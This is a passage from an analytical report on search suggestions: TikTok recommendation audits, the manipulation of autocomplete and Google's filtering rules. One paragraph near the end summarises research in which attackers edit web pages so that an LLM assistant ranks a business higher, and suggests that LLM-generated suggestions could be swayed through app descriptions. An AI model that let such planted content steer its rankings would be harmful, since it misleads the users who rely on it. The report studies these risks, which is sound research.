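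A federal judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, dismissed the complaint on 20 July 2026. According to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*, she did so because other people own most of the copyrighted material in search results, and Google had not plausibly alleged that its blocking system operated with their authority. She permanently dismissed the claim over ordinary search results but let Google refile the rest. In August Google added licensing terms to its complaint, according to Southern's *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms* (2026), presumably to show that it had such authority. The judge dismissed that version too on 9 November and gave Google 21 days to amend it again, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026).

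Google sued a business that resells its results, and the case wasn't aimed at researchers. But a win would have given Google a copyright argument against anyone who gets past its blocking system, which some auditors have to do. The dismissals weaken that argument, but they don't give auditors a right of access, and Google can still block their programs.

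## Tests of search suggestions on TikTok

Auditors of Google and Bing type a prefix or a name and record the suggestions. TikTok often suggests searches to people who have typed nothing, so researchers have instead recorded the suggestions that accompany particular videos, or created test accounts to see what the platform shows a given kind of user. Most of these studies are smaller than the audits of search engines, and campaign groups ran some of them.

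### Suggestions that need no typing

TikTok displays search recommendations below videos, at the top of the comments, as highlighted words within the comments, and in the search bar on the page for a single video, according to *TikTok Search Recommendations*. The highlighted phrases are blue, according to the Daily Dot, and tapping one opens the search results. The app also has a list of suggested searches headed "you may like". By 2025 YouTube Shorts had similar recommendations and Instagram was planning them.

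Without a prefix to narrow the choice, ranking by popularity would give everyone the same list of the most common searches. TikTok therefore needs other information to choose recommendations that suit a particular video or viewer. It tells creators that AI generates the recommendations from a "variety of factors", but names only viewers' comments and the searches people make after watching. The words spoken in a video may also be a factor.

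A person watching a make-up tutorial on TikTok may have no search in mind, so a search recommendation beneath the video supplies the subject as well as the wording. Google's defence of autocomplete, that it helps with a search the user already intends, doesn't apply here. TikTok also has commercial reasons to prompt searches, since it sells advertising on its results pages and counts "search value" among the four factors that determine what eligible creators earn.

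### Videos by Dutch influencers

For *TikTok Search Recommendations*, Taylor Annabell and colleagues collected recommendations from the accounts of the ten most-followed Dutch influencers on TikTok between January and July 2024. They found 92 recommendations under videos and 167 in the comments, on 110 videos in all. They also tracked the videos over three consecutive days, during which recommendations appeared, disappeared and changed, so checking each video only once would have produced a different set.

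The team then sorted the recommendations by theme. Some were harmless, such as questions about which languages a creator speaks, and some named products, such as a "milk jelly blush". Many were about the creators' private lives. On one day, 18 of the 23 recommendations on videos by the influencer Nilab Kar dealt with personal relationships, including "nilab kar and her ex", although the videos mentioned no current or former partner.

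Annabell and colleagues think these phrases reflect speculation in the comments. This is plausible, because TikTok says it uses comments, but they don't report comparing the phrases with the comments under the same videos. Whatever their source, the phrases make the gossip more visible, because even viewers who never open the comments can see below the video that people are wondering about Kar's ex.

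The recommendation "Nikkie as a boy" appeared on two videos by NikkieTutorials, a make-up creator who is a trans woman. Annabell and colleagues regard it as misgendering that invites intrusive speculation. None of the words is offensive, and a similar phrase under a video about a male singer would be an ordinary search for childhood photographs. A filter would need information about the creator, not just the words, to distinguish the two cases.

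Creators may not know which searches TikTok recommends on their videos, because it doesn't notify them. They can block words from their comments, and TikTok has told reporters that this also keeps the words out of recommendations, but its official guidance doesn't mention this. In the team's tests, viewers could report a recommendation in the comments but not one below the video. Because TikTok uses comments to generate recommendations, organised groups can also influence them, and there were reports of attempts to manipulate TikTok's search for candidates in Romania's annulled presidential election.

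The study gives examples and does not estimate how often recommendations are harmful. The ten most-followed creators in a country probably attract more gossip than anyone else on the platform, so Kar's 18 out of 23 is weak evidence about an ordinary user's videos.

### German party names

After someone searches, TikTok also shows a list of related searches called "Others Searched For". AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, studied the list with the TikTok audit team of interface, a Berlin think tank. According to interface's *TikTok Audit*, the team had already published an analysis of suggested searches about the Israel-Hamas war in October 2023.

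For the German study, the researchers searched for the names of parties and candidates during the four weeks before an election, presumably the European Parliament election of 9 June 2024, as the study's results came out in mid-July. AI Forensics' *Analysing Tiktok's "Others Searched For" Feature* (2024) reports 254 suggestions on searches for nine parties. Many were phrased as clickbait, and TikTok seemed to have chosen them for engagement rather than relevance.

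A quarter of the suggestions, or about 64, pointed to a different party from the one in the search. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) was the most frequent of these, appearing in suggestions for every party except the left-wing Die Linke and the liberal FDP.

The researchers considered another 8 percent of the suggestions, about 20, to contain possible dog whistles for right-wing narratives, meaning phrases that sound harmless to most people but carry a message for a particular group. One example was "califat in Germany". It could appeal to people who fear a Muslim takeover, but it could also refer to news that demonstrators in Hamburg had called for a caliphate in late April. The 8 percent is therefore not a rate of false or misleading suggestions.

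Of the researchers' 60 search terms, 21, including "AfD" and "FDP", never produced any suggestions. The researchers concluded that TikTok had disabled suggestions for these terms, perhaps with a blocklist. This inference is safer than the similar one about Google's empty lists for social groups, because a shortage of searches can't explain an empty list for a major party's name just before an election.

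Someone who searched for "AfD" saw no suggestions, while someone who searched for one of its rivals might see a suggestion about the AfD. TikTok had apparently blocked suggestions for certain searches but had not stopped the party's name from appearing in suggestions for others. The empty list for "FDP" may also help explain why the AfD never appeared in suggestions for that party.

The figures don't establish that TikTok favoured the AfD. A suggestion about banning the party would count as a reference to it, as would one about joining it. The AfD was also unusually strong on the platform. Degeling (2024), in *Is TikTok a Systemic Risk for Democracy?*, lists a study that attributed "guerrilla tactics" to the party in the European campaign, and a test before the Brandenburg state election in which the AfD was over-represented in the video feeds of accounts with various political positions.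 If many people who looked up other parties went on to search for the AfD, an accurate list of what others searched for would show the same skew. Only TikTok's query log could show whether they did.

The project also found that 67 percent of German TikTok users aged 18 to 24 regularly use the search function, so the suggestions could reach many young voters, though the figure doesn't show how many read or followed them. Degeling, a co-author of the study, told an audience later in 2024 that people often overestimate the influence of social media on voting.

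### Accounts registered as 13-year-olds

The tests that drew the most attention concerned children. In April 2025 the campaign group Global Witness noticed TikTok suggesting sexual searches to child accounts while it was working on another project. It told TikTok, which said it had taken immediate action. The group tested again in late July and early August with four new accounts and found the same problem, according to the BBC's *TikTok recommends porn to children, says report*.

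Global Witness published its findings on 3 October 2025. Nicolaci da Costa reported in *TikTok searches pushed 13-year-olds toward pornographic content, report says* for CNN that Global Witness had created seven accounts in all. The researchers used factory-reset phones in the United Kingdom with no search history, and gave dates of birth that made each user 13, the minimum age for an account. They turned on restricted mode, which TikTok says limits exposure to material such as "sexually suggestive content".

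On three of the accounts, sexualised suggestions appeared the first time the researchers tapped the search bar. The researchers reached pornography within a few clicks on all seven accounts. In one case, they only had to choose a suggested search, according to The Christian Institute's *TikTok blasted for suggesting hardcore porn to 13-year-olds*. Uploaders had embedded the explicit clips in innocent-looking material, which got them past TikTok's moderation.

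The suggestions could not have reflected what the user had watched or searched for, which is how platforms often explain unpleasant recommendations, because the accounts were new. TikTok's guidelines describe its search suggestions as "relevant to you", but the platform knew little more about these users than a country, a phone and an age of 13. The sexual terms must have come from a list that TikTok was willing to show a new 13-year-old user.

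Seven accounts are enough to show that TikTok's protections could fail, but too few to measure how often they did. If the accounts were a random sample of new ones, three in seven would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 16 to 75 percent. The test also had no adult accounts for comparison, so it can't show whether the age setting partly worked, by reducing how many of these terms appeared, or had no effect.

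Global Witness says that TikTok's search algorithms "actively push minors towards pornographic content". The test supports this as a claim about what TikTok displays, but it doesn't show how children respond, because adult researchers chose what to tap. The researchers also saw comments from other users complaining about sexual search recommendations. This is evidence that the problem wasn't confined to test accounts, but those users' ages are unknown.

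TikTok said it had immediately investigated the claims, removed content that broke its rules and improved its search suggestions. It had given a similar assurance after the April finding, and the problem was still there in the summer.

People vs Big Tech's *TikTok parental controls fail to protect children* (2026) describes four accounts that researchers created in the United Kingdom between 29 and 31 May 2026, again on reset phones with an age of 13 and restricted mode on. Unlike Global Witness, these researchers typed searches. On two accounts they started with weight loss and moved on to a term linked to anorexia, and on the other two they started with sadness and depression and moved on to self-harm. On one of the self-harm accounts, TikTok said that others had searched for a tutorial on cutting, in a deliberately misspelled phrase.

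The account had already searched for self-harm, so this related search took an existing interest further. It is no less dangerous for that, because a child who looks up self-harm may want to find others who feel the same way, while a tutorial offers a method. The app-search system that Yuan and colleagues built suggests crisis hotlines in a comparable situation. People vs Big Tech found many harmful videos in its test but quotes only this one suggestion, and the other account that searched for self-harm apparently didn't get it. TikTok did not respond to the group's request for comment.

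The two tests are not fully independent, because Ava Lee, who spoke for Global Witness in 2025, was running People vs Big Tech by the time of the second. Both groups were also campaigning for stricter regulation. A repeat by someone else would therefore be useful, and it should be fairly easy because both groups described their set-up in detail.

Global Witness's report quoted a media lawyer, Mark Stephens, who considered the findings a clear breach of the Online Safety Act, the British law whose child-protection duties took effect on 25 July 2025. On 15 July 2026 the regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into whether TikTok is meeting its duty to protect children from harmful content, according to *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026). Ofcom said its concern was how TikTok works out which users are children, and the announcement doesn't mention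 search suggestions. Better age checks would not have changed the results for these test accounts, since all of them were registered as belonging to 13-year-olds.

### Where a suggested wording can lead

A search suggestion matters most when following it changes what a person sees. Two studies help show how much the wording of a query can change TikTok's search results. The researchers supplied the queries in both studies, so neither measures what TikTok suggests.

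Jamie, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, tested searches about breast cancer. They created 30 accounts, all with the profile of a 45-year-old American woman, and divided them into six groups of five. They used a language model to write 14 queries for each group, based on post titles from a breast cancer forum. Three groups searched as if they had noticed a symptom and three as if they were in treatment. Within each set, one group used clinical language ("core needle biopsy breast"), one looked for other patients' experiences ("breast cancer not alone") and one favoured alternative medicine or rejected standard care ("breast swelling herbal remedies", "avoid biopsy breast lump").

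Between 15 and 21 May 2026, the accounts made 420 searches on TikTok's website and collected up to 25 videos per search. A language model examined a screenshot of each video. It classified 7,199 of the 9,020 results as relevant to cancer and flagged those that appeared to promote a false or unsupported claim.

| Type of query | Noticing a symptom | In treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 6.3% (88 of 1,405) | 7.1% (87 of 1,229) |
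| Other patients' experiences | 3.8% (41 of 1,074) | 3.2% (33 of 1,032) |
| Alternative medicine | 54.1% (547 of 1,011) | 53.5% (775 of 1,448) |

For someone who had noticed a symptom, alternative-medicine queries returned misinformation at 8.6 times the rate of clinical ones. Searches for other patients' experiences were just as informal but had the lowest rate of all, so everyday language was not the reason. False claims appeared throughout the results, so skipping the first few videos would not have avoided them.

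Although the study covered thousands of videos, each figure in the table rests on only 14 queries, so the size of the gap is less certain than it may appear. Jamie and colleagues allowed for this in a statistical model that compares the odds of misinformation, meaning the number of flagged videos divided by the number of others. The odds were 17.6 times as high for alternative-medicine queries, with a 95 percent interval from 8.4 to 37.3. If the clinical rate is 6.3 percent, that interval corresponds to a misinformation rate between about 36 and 71 percent. Even the lower end is more than five times the clinical rate. The model that labelled the videos could also have missed spoken false claims, because it had only a still image and the visible text.

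The danger from suggestions would arise if TikTok offered alternative-medicine wording to people who had searched in clinical terms. Suppose it did so for everyone who made a clinical search about a symptom, and a share a of them took the suggestion instead of reading their original results. If everyone watched the same number of videos about cancer, the average percentage of misinformation would be

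(1 − a) × 6.3 + a × 54.1.

If 1 percent of people accepted, the average would rise from 6.3 to 6.8 percent, and if 10 percent accepted, it would reach 11.1 percent. A person who accepted would see 54.1 percent in either case. No one outside TikTok knows how often it makes such suggestions or what share of people accept them, and the study did not record the suggestions its accounts saw.

The study found that videos with misinformation were substantially more likely to have comments that promoted unsupported treatments or opposed standard care. Since TikTok says it uses comments to generate recommendations, a viewer of such a video might receive a suggested search for a treatment promoted in the comments. This would be straightforward to test by comparing the recommendations under the videos that the model flagged with those under accurate ones.

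Jamie and colleagues also point out that all their imagined searchers already knew what kind of information they wanted. They did not test someone who has found a lump and doesn't know what to look for. Suggestions probably matter most to that person. Niu and Kelly's laboratory study also implies this, since less expert searchers used more suggestions.

The other study, *Recommending Hate* (Matlach, Castillo and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism. The researchers searched TikTok for 12 racist and misogynistic slurs against Black, Romani, and Arab or Muslim women, three each in English, French, German and Hungarian. They call these queries "search prompts", but they chose and typed them themselves. In July and August 2024, they examined the first 25 results for each slur, a total of 300 images and videos.

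In 197 of the 300 videos, the people on screen appeared to belong to the group that the slur targets. Only 10 contained the full slur anywhere in the video, its description or its top comments, and two of those were critical of it. In 62 cases the researchers found no connection in the text. Someone who typed a slur would therefore mostly find ordinary people who had not used the word, and could then harass them.

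The researchers judged ethnicity by appearance and did not compare the slurs with neutral names for the same groups. A neutral search would presumably also return members of the group, so the 197 doesn't measure how much of the association came from the slur itself. Some matches had a simple cause. For example, a Hungarian slur led to some Romani people's videos because it included a word they use for themselves.

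The report is still relevant to suggestions because it found that TikTok had not blocked searches for these terms. A service that fails to detect a slur in searches may also fail to detect it in suggestions. The study did not address whether TikTok ever suggested any of the 12 terms.

### How long the findings last

Researchers use test accounts because they can control everything the accounts do. They can give two accounts the same age, phone and location and vary a single action between them, which is impossible with real users. But the results describe only a few artificial users on particular days.

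In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat earlier audits of the platform's main video feed. They ran automated accounts in pairs on TikTok's website. In each pair, one account was a control, while the other differed in one respect, such as location, or liked or watched certain videos. The accounts scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart.

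The work took about nine months of one person's time, spread over five months, because the website had changed and the old software no longer ran properly. The earlier audit had found that following a creator changed the feed most, but in the team's version, run in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years later, watch time had the strongest effect. The difference may be partly technical. TikTok's own records of the accounts, which the team obtained under European data protection law, suggested that the recommendation system had ignored the accounts' likes and follows in some tests.

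Measuring personalisation differently, or slightly changing an account's topics of interest, could reverse a finding. But when the team repeated some of the tests soon afterwards, it got the same results. The audits appear to have described TikTok reliably at the time without being a good guide to what the platform would do a few years later.

Mosnar and colleagues studied the video feed, but nobody appears to have repeated a published audit of TikTok's search suggestions in the same way. Suggestions probably change faster than the feed's basic rules because they depend on recent comments and searches. Annabell's team saw them change within three days. TikTok has also altered the feature since some of the tests. It announced improvements after the Global Witness report, so the finding about sexual suggestions may no longer hold.

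The German and Dutch results both date from 2024, so they are evidence of what the system has produced but may not match what users see in late 2026. The general problem is likely to outlast the specific phrases. For instance, as long as TikTok draws on comments for its suggestions, gossip in the comments can become a recommended search.

Researchers also need to say clearly which version of TikTok they tested, because a result from one version may not apply to another. Jamie and colleagues and Mosnar and colleagues used the website, while the two groups that tested child accounts used phones, as most young people presumably do. On the website, following a creator did not seem to work, even for accounts that people ran by hand.

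Data from TikTok would solve some of these problems, but its research API leaves out search recommendations and offers only part of the comments and search queries the recommendations are based on. Outside researchers can count the suggestions shown to their own accounts, but they can't find out how many people saw or tapped a phrase such as "Nikkie as a boy".

Better test accounts could still settle some questions about cause. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) presents a way to audit the mobile app and clone a test account, so that several copies start with the same history. The paper studies the controls users have over their feed, but its method would suit search suggestions well. Researchers could have one clone tap a recommended search while another ignores it, then compare the videos and suggestions each receives. This would measure how much one tap changes what TikTok shows next,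 but not the effect on the person watching.

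## Deliberate manipulation of suggestions to gain or destroy visibility

Search services base their suggestions largely on user activity, so anyone who can produce enough of the right activity can change the suggestions. A popularity ranking counts searches regardless of why people made them.

Several groups have reasons to manipulate suggestions. A business wants its name to appear when someone types the kind of product it sells and hasn't yet chosen a supplier. Reputation firms have clients who want damaging suggestions removed. Political campaigns want their candidates to look popular, activists want attention for a cause, and someone with a grudge may want to link an enemy's name to a scandal.

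Outsiders can't delete searches from a log, so to remove a suggestion they usually have to promote others until it drops off the list. In the invented cat example, the 101 extra searches that would add "why are cats evil" would also push out the question about cucumbers.

### A count of manipulated autocompletions

In *Game of Missuggestions* (2018), Wang, Mi and colleagues, a team of American security researchers, made the only large count of manipulated suggestions. They collected autocompletions from Google, Bing and Yahoo every day from 9 February to 9 May 2017. For the prefix "online backup free download", for example, Google suggested "strongvault online backup free download". Strongvault installed adware and hijacked the user's browser.

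Their method relies on faking searches being easy and filling the web with pages about a product being hard. A product that many people really search for should appear in the results for its subject. The well-known brand Norton appeared often in the top 20 results for "online backup free download", while Strongvault was not in the top 100.

The researchers trained their software on 150 suggestions that manipulation companies had posted online as examples of their work, along with 300 ordinary ones. The software first analyzed only the wording, measuring how close each suggestion was in meaning to its prefix and whether it contained rare words such as an obscure brand name. This reduced 114 million prefix-suggestion pairs to about one million suspicious ones.

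The software then searched for the suspicious suggestions and compared the results with those for the prefix alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.08 for the known manipulated suggestions and 0.33 for the ordinary ones. Other warning signs were a small number of results and results from websites that few people visit.

The software flagged about 460,000 pairs, or 0.4 percent of the total. The rate was 0.48 percent on Google, 0.37 percent on Bing and 0.2 percent on Yahoo. About a sixth of the flagged suggestions on Google were in the top three places, where people look most.

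Manipulated suggestions appeared for 4.13 percent of prefixes about loans, the highest rate of any subject, compared with 0.48 percent for travel. Google had banned advertisements for payday loans, but the researchers found 536 prefixes about them with manipulated suggestions, some of which included a lender's web address. At least 20 percent of the flagged suggestions promoted things like gambling sites or malware. For 5.6 percent of them, the top 20 search results included a hacked or malicious site. One campaign used 245 suggestions to lead people to 1,672 sites, most of which tried to get visitors to download malware.

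The flagged suggestions stayed on Google's list for an average of 34 days, compared with 63 for legitimate ones. Both figures are probably too low, because the researchers collected data for only three months and could not see how long suggestions had been listed before then or how long they stayed afterwards.

### How reliable the count is

Wang and colleagues checked 1,000 pairs by hand and judged the software right 95.4 percent of the time. They called a suggestion manipulated if it promoted something too obscure to stand out in ordinary results or conflicted with what the user seemed to want. The software looked for much the same signs, so the check mostly confirms that it applied the researchers' criteria correctly.

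Those criteria could also catch innocent suggestions. By the researchers' estimate, about 95 percent of the flagged suggestions named an unpopular product alongside words from the prefix. One pattern they list is a name added to "phoenix divorce attorney", but clients might type such a search because they half remember who a friend recommended. Only the search company could tell from its log whether the searches came from clients or from a paid campaign. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily verify their findings.

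The software would also have missed some kinds of manipulation. Because it looked for obscure names, it would probably have passed over a bland phrase such as "biography" or "reviews" that someone had promoted to push "fraud" off the list. The count therefore provides a good deal of evidence about advertising but almost none about attempts to bury unwanted suggestions.

The 0.4 percent share may not apply to suggestions in general either. The researchers started with a million phrases from a list of those that, according to its publisher, cost advertisers the most, and added gambling and medicine terms. People have more reason to manipulate those searches than most others, so the overall rate was probably lower.

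### The trade in suggestions

Wang and colleagues also bought the service, which is better evidence that manipulation works than their count is. They paid a company to promote a phrase for a website they had set up, and recorded the visitors who arrived from Google. The company hired people around the United States to search for the phrase. The site received an average of 5.4 visits a day, and within a month the phrase was at the top of the autocomplete list. This was one purchase, and a phrase competing with very popular searches would presumably have needed far more activity.

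American providers charged $370 a month, $1,200 a month or a flat $2,500, and said the work would take one to three months. Two Chinese services, which covered search engines such as Baidu, charged between $1 and $20 a day. Some providers hired people, while others used software that made their customers' computers search for one another's phrases.

It is unclear whether buyers made money. The researchers estimated the monthly value of a manipulated suggestion by multiplying three averages:

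584 searches × 0.713 chance of clicking a result × $0.23 per click ≈ $95.

That is about a quarter of the lowest American price. A buyer might still profit, because a new loan customer or divorce client is worth far more than 23 cents. But the sellers may have faked some of the 584 searches, in which case the estimate is too high.

The sellers' own figures are even less reliable. One Chinese provider's figures came to $569,000 a week in revenue from 465,000 suggestions. Its prices started at $2 a day, so it would have earned at least $6.5 million a week if customers had paid for every suggestion. Many of the suggestions may have been inactive or unpaid.

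There is less research on burying suggestions. Kayser-Bril reported in 2020 that some companies paid workers on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk small sums to search for particular terms in order to push down suggestions a client disliked. He gives no prices or success rates.

### What has changed since 2017

No later study appears to have repeated the count, so the present scale of manipulation is unknown. Search engines have changed their ranking and filtering since 2017, and the sellers have presumably adapted. Individual cases are also hard to judge from outside. *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* describes Google's suggestions for George Floyd in early June 2020, shortly after a police officer killed him, as a possible case of manipulation, though one that is hard to prove.

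Some researchers have since turned to answers written by AI systems. *GEOHunter* (2026) maps a network engaged in generative engine optimisation, which means shaping web pages so that AI systems will mention or recommend something. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026) studies an assistant that reads web pages and ranks businesses or services. The attacker tries to move a business or service up the list, but can edit only one page that already mentions it. The study starts after the page has reached the model, so it doesn't test whether the attack would get through a live search system.

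Suggestions generated by a language model could be open to the same kind of attack. The app-search system that Yuan and colleagues built gives its language model the descriptions of apps, and the people who write those descriptions want their apps to be found. They might be able to influence the suggestions through the descriptions, without faking any searches. The system also uses search logs and checks its output, which might limit the effect. No published study appears to have tested this kind of manipulation on search suggestions.

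### "Bisan and Motaz NFL"

Soon after search recommendations appeared on TikTok in 2022, users discovered they could influence the recommendations by commenting on videos, according to DiBenedetto's Mashable article *How 'blue comments' turned the TikTok algorithm into a protest tool*. Some left comments designed to produce a recommendation hinting at a scandal involving a creator they disliked.

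Activists used the same method to draw attention to the war in Gaza. A digital marketer called Angie Marie began a campaign that became known as Operation Watermelon, after the fruit that symbolises support for Palestinians. Participants chose creators with large audiences and filled the comments on their videos with references to Gaza.

During the Super Bowl in February 2024, people commented "Bisan and Motaz would absolutely crush this!!!" on videos of the halftime show, referring to the Palestinian journalists Bisan Owda and Motaz Azaiza. TikTok then recommended the search "Bisan and Motaz NFL" on several videos, so football fans who had never heard of either journalist saw their names.

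Zee Feed's *'Alix Earle Ceasefire'* reports a similar result. The campaign targeted Alix Earle, who makes beauty and fashion videos, until "Alix Earle ceasefire" trended on TikTok, although Earle had not called for a ceasefire. Angie Marie said the phrase prompted people to ask questions and that some became pro-Palestinian as a result, but there are no independent figures on this.

The clearest sign that the comments reached anyone is a January 2024 video by Jen Hamilton, a nurse with a large following. After finding watermelons and facts about Gaza in her comments, she said in the video that she had looked into the war properly for the first time that day. She was responding to the comments themselves, so her case doesn't show that search recommendations had the same effect.

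### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a little-known ultranationalist, won the first round of Romania's presidential election in late November 2024 with almost 23 percent of the vote. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the result, after the release of intelligence documents alleging cyberattacks and a covert online campaign.

*Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, describes a channel on the messaging app Telegram that gave Georgescu's supporters more than 1,800 photos and videos to edit and share. The channel had nearly 8,000 subscribers at its peak. Supporters also posted repetitive comments on videos by rival candidates, celebrities and news channels, which DFRLab says helped to get Georgescu's name recommended in TikTok's search bar. A screenshot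 from the account of Elena Lasconi, another candidate, shows his name as a suggested search.

Some of the accounts did not belong to real supporters. In December 2024 TikTok removed a network of 27,217 accounts that a seller of fake engagement had operated to promote Georgescu and the far-right party AUR, according to VSquare, an investigative news site. The network had only 70,800 followers, fewer than three per account, but it mostly posted comments, which people see whether or not they follow the commenter.

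The screenshot is weak evidence that the comments caused the recommendation. DFRLab began its investigation in late November, around the time of the vote. After the first round, Georgescu's name was the biggest news in the country, and Lasconi was his opponent in the planned runoff. Many people watching her videos would then have searched for him, and TikTok says it uses such searches to choose recommendations.

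An experiment reported by the Romanian news site Recorder.ro is more persuasive. Levi Elekes, an entrepreneur, invented a politician and used software to give a video a million views in an hour, along with fake likes and comments. TikTok then recommended the invented politician in its search bar. Because the politician didn't exist, the recommendation could not have come from real public interest. The experiment shows that fake activity can produce a recommendation, but not that it did so for Georgescu.

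It is also unclear how much the recommendations affected the election. None of these investigations measured how many people saw Georgescu's name in the search bar, tapped it or changed their vote because of it. The campaign also used influencers, hashtags and thousands of videos, and DFRLab does not determine how much of the support on TikTok was real. Others later made money from the same methods. EPDE's *The inauthentic network industry on TikTok* (2025), a policy brief from a network of European election observers, describes an industry selling disguised political promotion before the 2025 rerun.

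### Campaigning or manipulation

It is normal for a political campaign to ask its supporters to talk about a candidate online. EPDE's *The Government Crisis and Manipulation on TikTok* calls for a clear distinction between legitimate coordination, such as citizens campaigning together for a politician, and coordinated inauthentic activity. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether real people are acting, whether they hide their connection, and whether the search suggestion misleads.

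| Case | Who acted | What was hidden | What the suggestion might imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid autocompletions | Hired searchers or software | The payment | That many people search for the product |
| "Bisan and Motaz NFL" | Volunteers | Little, since the campaign was public | That the journalists had some connection with the NFL |
| "Alix Earle ceasefire" | Volunteers | Little | That Earle had taken a position on the war |
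| Georgescu's name in TikTok's search bar | Volunteers and fake accounts | Who paid for the fake accounts | That many viewers were looking him up |

Whether searchers had any interest in what they were searching for matters more than whether they were real people. If being real were enough, much of the paid trade would be acceptable. The hired searchers in the test purchase were real people making real searches, and the seller presented this as a reason the method was hard to detect. The volunteers in Operation Watermelon did care about Gaza, even if their comments about the halftime show were bait.

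The two TikTok campaigns differ more clearly in how secret they were. Angie Marie explained her plan in public videos, so anyone who wondered about a recommendation could find out where it came from. In Romania, TikTok reportedly admitted to officials that it had failed to detect a paid campaign by influencers, and people reading comments from fake accounts couldn't tell who was behind them. In both cases, a viewer who saw only the recommendation couldn't have known its source, because TikTok doesn't disclose which comments produced it.

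The activists have a weaker case on whether their suggestions mislead people. "Bisan and Motaz NFL" is odd but unlikely to leave anyone with a damaging false belief. "Alix Earle ceasefire" implies that she said something she did not. The German court used similar reasoning when it found that "Scientology" after a man's name made a factual claim, though a call for a ceasefire is not an accusation. Georgescu's name alone makes no claim, but if fake accounts put it among the suggestions, people are misled into thinking the public was searching for him.

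These questions leave out the creators whose videos the campaigners used. DiBenedetto reports that fans of one creator described Operation Watermelon's comments as harassment and that, according to an organiser, TikTok removed some comments on another creator's videos for "bullying and harassment". Even an open, voluntary and accurate campaign can therefore put unwelcome pressure on someone who has little control over the searches that TikTok recommends on their videos.

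## How suggestions are filtered and what filtering achieves

People can do little about unwelcome searches suggested beside their name, but the company that runs the search box can remove a suggestion for everyone. Google has the longest public record of doing this, and it has widened its removal rules several times since 2016, often after complaints.

### How Google's rules developed

Google says it introduced its rule on people's names in 2016. The rule blocks offensive or hurtful completions for named people, so that users don't form an impression of someone from the suggestions alone. Google described the filter that June in reply to SourceFed's video about Hillary Clinton. If Google's explanation is right, the rule was already causing the gaps that SourceFed noticed, so the video can't have prompted the rule. Lawsuits like those in Germany and France are a more likely cause.

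Outsiders knew less about how Google treated religious groups. According to an article from Santa Clara University, Danny Sullivan, then the editor of the trade site Search Engine Land, thought Google had stopped offering suggestions about religions in 2011. In December 2016, the Guardian found that Google was still suggesting "are jews evil". In February 2017, Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google was testing a way for users to report suggestions. Sullivan later joined Google and wrote its 2018 explanation of autocomplete.

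In that explanation, Google said it was widening two rules. Its ban on hateful suggestions, which had covered ten listed characteristics such as race, religion, age and gender, would now cover prejudice against any person or group. The rule on violence would also cover suggestions that glorify or trivialise atrocities or disparage their victims. Google allowed exceptions for a compelling public interest. It could also keep a sensitive song lyric or book title if the suggestion included a word such as "lyrics" or "book".

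Age and gender were therefore protected categories before 2018, so a gap in the written rules can't explain why Leidinger and Rogers found in 2023 that Google filtered both only lightly. Either Google was applying the rules unevenly, or its software was worse at recognising insults about age and gender.

In September 2020, before the American presidential election, Google stopped showing suggestions that people could read as claims for or against a candidate or party, or as claims about how to vote. According to Engadget, "you can vote by" would no longer bring up "phone", and "donate to" should not bring up a party or candidate. The rule also covers "you can't vote by", for which "phone" would usually be a correct ending. Google therefore avoided having to decide which claims about voting were true, but it also removed accurate ones.

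The changes Google made in July 2024, after complaints that it was hiding the attempt on Donald Trump's life, were different because Google apparently corrected its software without rewriting its rules. In March 2025, Google still said it had last updated its autocomplete policy in February 2024, so the published rules don't show the correction.

### The rules now in force

Google bars suggestions that are dangerous, harassing, hateful, sexually explicit, terrorist, violent or vulgar. Its help page lists four more rules that apply only to autocomplete. Some of these rules bar even true statements.

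| Subject | What Google says it blocks | Is a true statement allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Positions for or against a politician or party, and claims about taking part in an election or its integrity | No exception for truth |
| Named people | Disparaging or sensitive terms, and private information that could lead to harassment or fraud | No exception for truth |
| Health | Claims that could be medically hazardous | The rule doesn't mention truth |
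| Serious malevolent acts | Accusations against people or groups without well-established evidence | Yes, if the evidence is good |

Google may make exceptions for artistic, educational, historical, documentary or scientific material, and for suggestions that help people understand current events. The last exception would cover a search about the Trump shooting, but it would help only if Google's software recognised the event as news.

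Google's software can also withhold a suggestion that breaks no rule if it estimates that the search is unlikely to return reliable pages, for example when rumours are spreading after a disaster. Google says it doesn't want people to think autocomplete is "somehow confirming" a rumour. This precaution makes sense only if some users take suggestions as statements, although Google told German judges that its suggestions made none.

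None of these texts mentions suggestions written by a language model or the AI-powered suggestions Google announced in May 2026 for its new search box. By June, Google was testing the new display in the follow-up box of AI Mode, its chat-style search, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Ask Anything Box With Autocomplete* (2026).

The general bans probably apply to generated suggestions. Google says its policies for search features cover "predictive and refinement features", a phrase broad enough to include them. It is less clear whether the four extra rules apply, since Google lists them under autocomplete. This matters most for elections and health. A generated question such as "why is the governor's tax plan better for families?" takes a side without being hateful or dangerous, so only the election rule would bar it.

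### How a filter finds what to remove

Search companies keep the details of their filters secret, partly to stop people working around them. The fullest public description comes from Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation*. They worked at Microsoft, which runs Bing, and took some of their examples from Bing's search logs.

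A company first has to find examples of bad suggestions. User reports help, but they arrive after people have seen the suggestion and mostly cover the most obvious cases. Companies may also pay testers to look for failures. They can collect common patterns, such as "is [person] ...", and read the most frequent endings. Software can look for queries that lead people to the same pages as a query already known to be offensive. This finds new wordings of familiar insults but tends to miss kinds of insult that nobody has yet identified.

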